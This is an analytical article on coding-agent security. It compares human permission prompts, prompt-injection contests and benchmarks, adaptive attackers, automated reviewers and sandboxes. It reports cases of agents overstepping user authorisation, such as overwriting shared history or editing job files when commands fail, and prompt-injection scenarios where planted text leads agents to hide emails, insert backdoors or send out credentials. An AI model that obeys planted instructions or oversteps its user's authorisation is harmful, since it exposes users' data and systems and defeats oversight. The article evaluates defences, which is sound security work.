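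Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment was closer to office work. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the number of attacks lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't fall below zero, and the experiment was too small to forecast accuracy at a rate of one attack in 100,000. The decline in accuracy is consistent with the rest of the research.

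Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects which remedy would work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. On this account, users can still recognise a bad command but are no longer ready to act on a suspicion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that people's attention drifts away from an uneventful task. In that case, users need something to bring their attention back, and lowering the bar for refusal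 would do little to help.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Permission prompts don't provide this feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on developers. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people started to count more things as threats when real ones became rare. But a developer who approves a command and sees the tests pass does get some feedback, and it nearly always confirms that approving was fine.

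Either the rarity of attacks or habituation to repeated prompts could explain the fall in refusals from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. Habituation would happen even if attacks were common, but in a session where every earlier prompt was harmless, both would reduce refusals over time.

Approving a command also differs from searching a picture because there is little to search in a short command. So I expect the shift in willingness to carry over to approving commands better than the tendency to stop looking too soon.

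### Planting known threats in live work

Many airports test whether their screeners would notice a bomb by adding images of weapons and explosives to X-rays of real bags, since they cannot wait for real bombs to find out. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the method. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then gives feedback. The share of inserted images that screeners report is a catch rate measured during real work. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

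The average at the airport in the study was 88%, but screeners who learn to spot bad fakes can score well without being any better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had put it in a bag.

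Many employers run a similar test by sending their staff imitation phishing emails and counting how many people click the link and how many report it. People are worst at detecting messages that look like their normal mail, so the result depends heavily on which message the employer sends, and a company could halve its click rate by sending a less convincing one.

Planting threats to measure people's behaviour can also change it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare letter among similar ones, and planted extra targets, with feedback, throughout the task. The students then found more of the real targets. In an eye-tracking version, the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when all the planted targets were of one kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. Planted deletions might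 therefore teach developers to notice deletions without making them any less likely to approve a hostile project script.

Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to people coming to believe that targets are more common. A company that often planted threats would therefore be measuring workers who were more alert than before the planting began. Planting threats is also not always the best way to improve detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not produce higher sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

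### What the same test would need in a coding agent

Anthropic has already shown how to make a planted prompt harmless by changing only the text on the screen. In a live product, the program would also have to keep the planted command away from the model, which might react to it. After the user answered, the program could explain the test and show the prompt for the real command.

Experiments on command approval could follow the mammography study's approach to consent. The radiologists agreed in advance to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. Anyone who tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was a test. A coding agent could ask users for the same general consent once, in its settings. People who agree may be more careful than those who decline, so the results would probably overstate how careful users are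 as a whole. Employers should not see individual scores, or developers will focus on spotting the tests.

The planted commands would have to vary in difficulty, from an obvious deletion to a transfer that fits the task, and the company would have to report results for each level separately. It would also need to count refusals of harmless commands that look alarming, because otherwise a user who had grown suspicious of everything would appear to be good at spotting attacks.

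A fair test must also follow the user's own settings. If an allow rule would have let the dangerous command run without an approval prompt, the program should record a miss instead of showing one, because the user would have had no chance to catch the command in a real attack. Many Claude Code users have broad allow rules, so this could lower the measured catch rate considerably.

Such a test would need far less data than an approval log. To estimate a catch rate to within three percentage points, a company needs at most about 1,070 planted prompts. If it planted one in every 2,000, it would need roughly 2.1 million prompts in total, and a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see a planted one about every four working weeks. The test would estimate the miss rate m, which is unknown from ordinary approval records. It would not measure how often attacks occur or how much harm they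 do, and an attacker who studied the planted prompts could still devise an attack the test had not included.

### Value at the measured catch rates

These catch rates can be used in the earlier calculation of when prompts are worth their cost. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack and each interruption costs 20 cents, prompts that stop 66.3% of attacks are worth their cost when a successful attack costs more than about $30,000. The threshold rises to about $147,000 at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, and to $400,000 at the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts.

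A high approval rate in ordinary work does not show that permission prompts are unnecessary, since Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of plainly dangerous commands. But the same result gives little reason to rely on the prompts as they now work. Anyone who does has to argue that developers do several times better in their own projects than the testers did in someone else's, and against attackers who disguise the command more carefully.

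## Contests and tests in which attackers try to steer agents

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, a dangerous command appeared on the screen, but no one had tricked an agent into proposing it. In attack tests, researchers or contestants plant instructions for an agent and count how often it obeys. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such competitions a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. Most attack tests include no user who could refuse the action, so they measure whether an attack can get the agent to attempt something harmful, which is the step before a permission prompt.

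### How a test works

Each test scenario needs a task from a user, one input that an outsider controls, a forbidden outcome and a way to judge whether that outcome occurred. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. A program checks whether the agent marked the message as read, and a language model judges the summary.

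In the coding scenarios, the agent works in a copy of a real open-source project, and the attacker controls something like a comment or a configuration file. The user might want a bug fix, and the forbidden outcome might be a backdoor, which is a hidden way into the program. The designers chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, so a permission prompt for one would look like part of the job.

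Researchers report the attack success rate in two ways. The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeed 40 times in total. The rate per attempt is 0.5%. The rate per scenario is 100% if they succeeded once in each scenario, but 2.5% if all the successes came in a single scenario.

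An attacker who can try again has a better chance than the rate per attempt suggests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance and 100 attempts give 63.4%. Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that 2025 model from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems:

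| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, where further attempts achieve little. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success from about one in 20 to nearly two in three.

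Attackers can also get many tries by reaching many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents that read it obey, about ten users are harmed, though each faced only one attempt.

### The contest published in March 2026

The largest public results come from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, which Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so these rates are now mainly useful for studying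 attacks and how to count them.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but contestants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios on which the researchers based their final figures, or about a third. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the forbidden action and then wrote a final message that gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to read only that message, and an attack they never notice does more damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its final message in about 53% of those cases, which gives its success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the conditions in only 24% of such cases, so it must have taken the forbidden action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published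 success rate.

The larger figures are the relevant ones for permission prompts, because a user who reads prompts would have had a chance to stop every attempted action, including those the agent would later have revealed.

The contestants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack, including the tools the agent had used, and they knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. The organisers describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. But the contest did not cover attacks that develop over several turns, which might succeed more often.

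The contestants' habits also affected the rates, because they submitted an attack for judging only when they thought it had worked. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and the rest count as failures. If only submissions counted as attempts, the overall success rate would be 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but anyone comparing this contest with another test needs to know what each one counted as an attempt.

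An average over 464 people can also hide how well the best of them did. One contestant produced 63 near-identical attacks that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company cannot count on facing only average attackers, and a good attack is easy to copy.

Attempts against coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email or shopping services. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, may have resembled the material companies use in safety training. If so, the lower rate might not carry over to unusual projects.

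Afterwards, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The difficulty of a set of attacks therefore depends heavily on which model the attackers practised on.

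### Newer models and newer attacks

Gray Swan holds further contests and turns the best attacks into a benchmark, a standard test that it can run on any model. The version in the September 2026 system card had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan had chosen because they worked on many models. The results for three Claude models were:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
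| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without the protections Anthropic built specifically against prompt injection. Fable 5.1 soon had a successor, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

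In July, Claude Opus 5's attack success rates were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to figures from its system card quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1% and 20.0% on the same test. By September the rates for Opus 5 had roughly doubled, but the model had not necessarily become weaker. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to test with its misuse filters on, which pass some requests to an older model. An attack success rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks used to test it.

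Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that contestants had not targeted, because attacks written for one model tend to work best against that model. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the published rates cover only attackers who have never practised on the model being tested. Once a company releases a model, real attackers can practise on it as much as they like.

### Attackers who adapt

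A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and gives results that can be compared over time, but nobody revises the attacks when they fail. In its system card, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

The card therefore includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained by trial and error on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used extended reasoning.

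| Model | First version | Stronger version | Stronger version, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The probes in the last column inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. They cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

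The attack success rate against Opus 5 is thus 0.4% on the benchmark and 91% with the stronger version of Shade. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the scenarios differ, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap. The first version of Shade succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios as the stronger version, so testing with the first version alone would have made the model seem much more resistant to attack.

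In the Fable 5.1 test, all of the stronger Shade's successful attacks came through responses by Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had passed about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The filter is meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking, but it sent much of the coding work to a model that was easier to steer. Users get the two models together, so the higher rate describes the product more fairly, though Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

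Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was then scored on and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every failure. These differences are a good reason not to expect a 91% success rate in practice, but they give less reason for confidence, because attackers can install a popular coding agent and practise on it undetected. They usually can't reproduce the victim's project and current task. The rate for a skilled attacker probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the benchmark and the stronger Shade.

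The coding results also leave out the final check on the agent's actions. Anthropic reports them with and without the probes, but not with the automated reviewer that must approve actions in auto mode, or with a user answering permission prompts. The results show how often attackers can steer the agent, but a reviewer would have stopped some of the resulting actions.

### No successes in 720 attempts

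For the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic commissioned a test that did include the reviewer. A company called Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex, in the versions available on 17 July. Success meant an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

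| Product and mode | Model | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0% |
| Claude Code, prompts off and no reviewer | Average of Anthropic's latest models | About 2 of 2,160, if these were the same three | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

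Anthropic paid for the test and had a product to launch, but it did not see the scenarios beforehand. It is less clear whether the choice of attacks favoured either company. The attackers had tuned them on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested, so the attacks were new to every model in the table. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work best on other Claude models, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic could have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its later models, which would make the attacks out of date for Claude but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

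Both products also used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs instead of the companies' own tools. Sharing a tool makes the products easier to compare, but it removes any protections that OpenAI and Anthropic put into their browser extensions. This matters more for OpenAI, whose models did worse on the browser tasks. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, which could change the result.

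Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. The usual way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask how high the true rate could be and still have a 5% chance of producing no successes in n attempts:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 720 attempts, the upper 95% limit, p, is about 0.4%, assuming the attempts were independent. They probably were not, because each scenario ran ten times, and a model that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again. In the extreme case where all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent results and the limit would be about 4%. The attack could then work in as many as one in 25 scenarios of this kind.

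Testing three models does not lower the second limit much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. Adding new scenarios would lower it far more than repeating the same ones. To bring the limit per scenario down to 0.4%, Trajectory Labs would have needed to test about 750 different scenarios without a successful attack.

The test is also weak evidence of what the automated reviewer contributes. With prompts off and no reviewer, only about two in 2,160 attempts against the Claude models succeeded, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. If the attempts were independent, auto mode would have had about a 14% chance of finishing with no successes even with a useless reviewer, and a 37% chance with one that stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The result is compatible with either an excellent reviewer or a mediocre one, and the models' own resistance accounts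 for most of it.

Codex had more room for improvement. The success rate of attacks on Codex fell by about 70% between Full Access and Auto-review, from 137 successes to 42, which is too large a drop to be chance. Some of the drop may be due to the sandbox, which Full Access mode removes.

Anthropic's own browser test is more informative about auto mode. Professional attackers prepared 110 scenarios by practising on Claude Opus 4.7, and each model then faced ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, about 66 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 29 against Fable 5.1. With auto mode on, one attempt succeeded against Fable 5 and none against Fable 5.1, so the safeguards prevented attacks that would otherwise have worked. But auto mode combines the probes with the reviewer, and Anthropic did not test them separately. The agents were also running in Claude Cowork, a product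 for general office work, so the result may not hold for shell commands.

These limits don't cover new kinds of attack, because the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. An attacker who knows about auto mode will look for a different kind. According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode in August 2026, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison had earlier responded to Anthropic's figures by asking for more independent confirmation.

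### Success rates and the frequency of attacks

Every attempt in these tests contains an attack, so the success rate measures how likely an attack is to work once an agent encounters it. It doesn't measure how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use. The number of attempts doesn't show this either, because prize money drew about 272,000 of them in three weeks, while Nakibly and Babo found only 43 hidden attacks on GitHub.

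How often users see a harmful permission prompt depends on how often agents read planted instructions and how often those instructions steer them. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction in one session out of 10,000. If the instruction steers the agent 0.5% of the time, a harmful prompt appears in one session out of two million. If it steers the agent half of the time, a harmful prompt appears in one session out of 20,000. A change in the number of attackers could produce the same hundredfold difference with no change in the model.

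Real attacks also differ from test attacks in their mix of crude and skilled attempts. Much of the planted text that researchers have found on the public web is crude, and a modern model ignores most of it. Benchmarks leave out the crude attempts, and contests reward people for improving theirs. A contest's success rate would therefore probably overstate the danger of typical planted text on the web, but it would be a more serious mistake to apply the web's low success rates to a determined attacker.

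A model that better resists planted instructions reduces q, the share of permission prompts that contain an attack, and so reduces the value of each prompt. This resistance is a better reason to show fewer prompts than a high approval rate is, because it concerns what happens during attacks. But users would be no better at recognising the remaining attacks, which would be rarer and would include those good enough to fool the model.

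## Tests of automated reviewers and of enforced limits

Even when planted instructions steer an agent, a reviewer can refuse the resulting action or the agent's environment can prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for their automated reviewers. Those rates vary so much with the kind of action tested that the rate for one kind is a poor guide to the rate for another.

### What the two reviewers check

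Claude Code's auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's March article, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because users can inspect the edits later through version control, a system that keeps earlier versions of each file. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and calls to other services, unless a narrow allow rule covers them. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the reviewer considers it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

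The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the output of the agent's tools, which is where planted instructions arrive. An attacker's text can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer often can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. The probes for planted text are separate from the reviewer and add a warning for the agent.

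Codex's reviewer has a narrower job but sees more context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox. It receives a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool output, and it can make its own read-only checks. This lets it trace a detail to its source, but it may also expose it to text planted by an attacker. Anthropic found that adding tool output and the agent's explanations made its own reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, but it did not publish the same comparison for attacks.

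Claude Code and Codex normally let the agent keep working after a refusal. Both tell the agent why the reviewer refused and instruct it to look for a safer approach, not another route to the same result. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the session. Codex interrupts the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but the permission covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

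### Auto mode's error rates in March 2026

For the March article, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 actions to 40, but it roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted this to reduce needless refusals. The miss rate therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a company will tolerate, just as people catch more threats when they refuse more readily.

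Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms may outnumber correct refusals. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would correctly refuse 83 of the 100 overeager ones and wrongly refuse about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be correct. If each refusal halted the session, users would soon switch the reviewer off. Because the agent continues working instead, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

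The 17% is the least certain of the final figures. It represents nine misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The rate for new cases could also be higher, because Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the quick check and to compare different inputs for the reviewer.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. This error should be less common in attacks, because users rarely write anything that resembles permission to send their passwords to a stranger. The lower miss rate for data theft is consistent with this. But an attacker can ask for something that looks like part of the task, as in the Sentry demonstration,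 and the reviewer may then treat the user's request as permission for the attack.

The table contains no test of prompt injection, and Anthropic's engineers had tuned the reviewer for overeagerness and honest mistakes. The data thefts are the closest substitute, because the reviewer never receives planted text and so gets much the same input whether an attacker or the agent's own error led to the theft. Many of the synthetic thefts were disguised, but Anthropic does not describe anyone revising them to get past the reviewer, as a real attacker would.

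### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found much higher error rates. The researchers wrote 128 requests for an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Each request made the user's general aim clear but often left the exact targets unclear, and similar items nearby were off limits. For each request, a fixed list defined which items the agent could touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked whether auto mode was right to allow or block each one.

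| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the reviewer | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |
| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |

The overall miss rate was high partly because the reviewer never examined file edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead. In many real projects, editing such a file would not cancel a job or delete anything, so the benchmark may overstate this problem. But some teams do control their servers through files in the project, and the reviewer would miss harmful edits to those files.

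Even among the actions it examined, the reviewer missed most of the unsafe ones and blocked almost a third of the safe ones. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no review, a difference of about four tasks in 128.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent had accidentally overstepped in everyday work, while the benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side. The benchmark has no attacker, only a cooperative user and an agent trying to help, so the 81.0% does not estimate how many attacks would succeed. The test covered only one agent model and four invented kinds of maintenance work. A language model judged the decisions, though a person agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

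Some of these errors come from missing information. A reviewer that receives no tool output can't look up who owns a job, and neither could a more capable model in the same position. The reviewer also missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer responds more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised it, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap.

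The exemption for file edits also matters for attacks. Under the design Anthropic described in March, auto mode would have let an agent add the secret lines to the Discord game bot without review. Auto-review would not have examined the edit either, because the file would have been inside the sandbox.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Reviewers also lack information when a command runs other code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines what the command does. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command.

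Depending on which of six existing safeguards was used, 35.3% to 94.1% of these dangerous tasks ended in harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 275 of which involved planted instructions, the range was 14.8% to 21.2%. One of the six was auto mode, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's own, so its results don't describe the product users get.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access and lists what the command changed, which protected files it read and what it tried to contact. After the run, a reviewer model decides whether to keep the result or undo it. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage and 6.7% of the broader set, and the system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins.

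Wu, Chen and colleagues designed both Caper and the tasks with hidden damage, so an independent test might be less favourable. Running a command first also won't reveal damage that happens later or needs a working network connection. But the twins show that better judgement wouldn't be enough, because neither a model nor a person can tell two identical commands apart by reading them.

### Tests with simulated attacks

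Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the reviewer in a two-week exercise. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

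Apollo had held back some attacks to test whether the improvement was general. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never examined.

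Anthropic did not report how many attacks the exercise included, or whether the strengthened reviewer also blocked harmless actions more often. The before-and-after comparison used the same attacks, so it doesn't show how well the strengthened reviewer would perform against attacks designed to beat it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weak points.

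OpenAI tested Auto-review separately on overeager actions and prompt injection, using synthetic examples of both. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of the overeager actions. On prompt injection, it caught 99.3% of the actions that ran outside code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When the researchers also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%, which means the miss rate rose 14-fold, from 0.7% to 9.8%.

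Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with it. If so, some of the 9.8% reflects strict labels rather than bad decisions. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or how often the researchers agreed, so readers can't correct the figure. Results were also less favourable in an outside test, where 5.83% of Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded with Auto-review on.

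Attacks are so rare in real traffic that Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate there would be almost the same whether it caught 90.2% or 99.3% of them.

### The case for and against replacing the user

Neither company claims that its reviewer is reliable enough to handle everything. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and report that testers found ways to mislead it. They expect to fix individual cases but not to reach certainty. Anthropic's documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

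The companies argue that an imperfect reviewer is still better than a tired user. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its most direct evidence is the comparison in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers refused 13.6%. OpenAI adds that frustrated users often turn off the protections altogether. The argument is convincing for people who approve out of habit or have stopped using prompts, because even a reviewer that misses most dangerous actions stops some of them.

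Willison accepts the argument about fatigue but doubts that a model can defend against attacks. In March, Willison objected that such defences are non-deterministic (the same input can produce different decisions) and asked for a sandbox that restricts files and the network by fixed rules. After the August announcement, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but doubted that any version of it could stop a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the project.

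Nobody can list in advance which actions a model reviewer will wrongly approve, whereas a sandbox's owner can list the servers it may contact. This is probably a bigger weakness than randomness. A reviewer that always missed the same 5.7% of thefts would not be random, but an attacker who found one of those thefts could use it every time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a hijacked agent made three attempts, each with an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 16% of the time. Stopping the agent after repeated refusals limits the number of attempts within a session, but the attacker can still target other users.

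*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people must stay involved because a vague request leaves out facts that only the user knows, such as which job they meant, and a better model can't supply them. Ji and colleagues' results support this point. Wang and colleagues also argue that text that misleads an agent could mislead the model reviewing the agent. That danger seems greater for Auto-review than for auto mode, because auto mode's reviewer doesn't see tool output.

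Wang and colleagues also cite their survey of 21 agent products as evidence. As of April 2026, all 21 kept people involved in security decisions, and they found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This evidence is already dated, because auto mode is now the default in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues concede that current approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Users' knowledge of what they meant protects them only if they read the prompt.

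Careful manual review is most justified for a small number of high-stakes changes. Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to live systems themselves. A developer changing a customer database knows which database it is, has a good reason to slow down and may see few such requests in a week. Anthropic's paid testers were in a very different position, so their low catch rate doesn't refute this advice.

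Users can also combine methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ask rule still produces a permission prompt in auto mode, so a team can require human approval for commands that touch live systems and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

### Limits that hold whoever approves

A reviewer judges whether an action is dangerous, and a better one lowers the miss rate m in the earlier calculation of when prompts are worthwhile. A sandbox makes no such judgment and instead lowers H, the harm from an attack that gets through.

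Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, recommends putting enforced limits first and using the model's own behaviour as a second line of defence. One reason is an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would find no mismatch in such a case, because the user has unknowingly submitted the attacker's request. A closed network would have blocked the transfer.

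An effective sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explained in 2025 that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret key it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Anthropic's May article reports that these limits also reduce interruptions, with Claude Code's sandbox cutting permission prompts by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project mostly without asking permission, but it has no network access by default. The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, not attacks stopped, and Anthropic doesn't give the sample or period behind it.

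Reducing approval prompts with a sandbox is safer than reducing them with a broad allow rule. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so approval is less necessary, whereas an allow rule removes the prompt but leaves the command as dangerous as before.

Claude Code also has deny rules, which block the actions they cover in every mode, including bypass mode. Auto mode adds a category of "hard denies", which are actions Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

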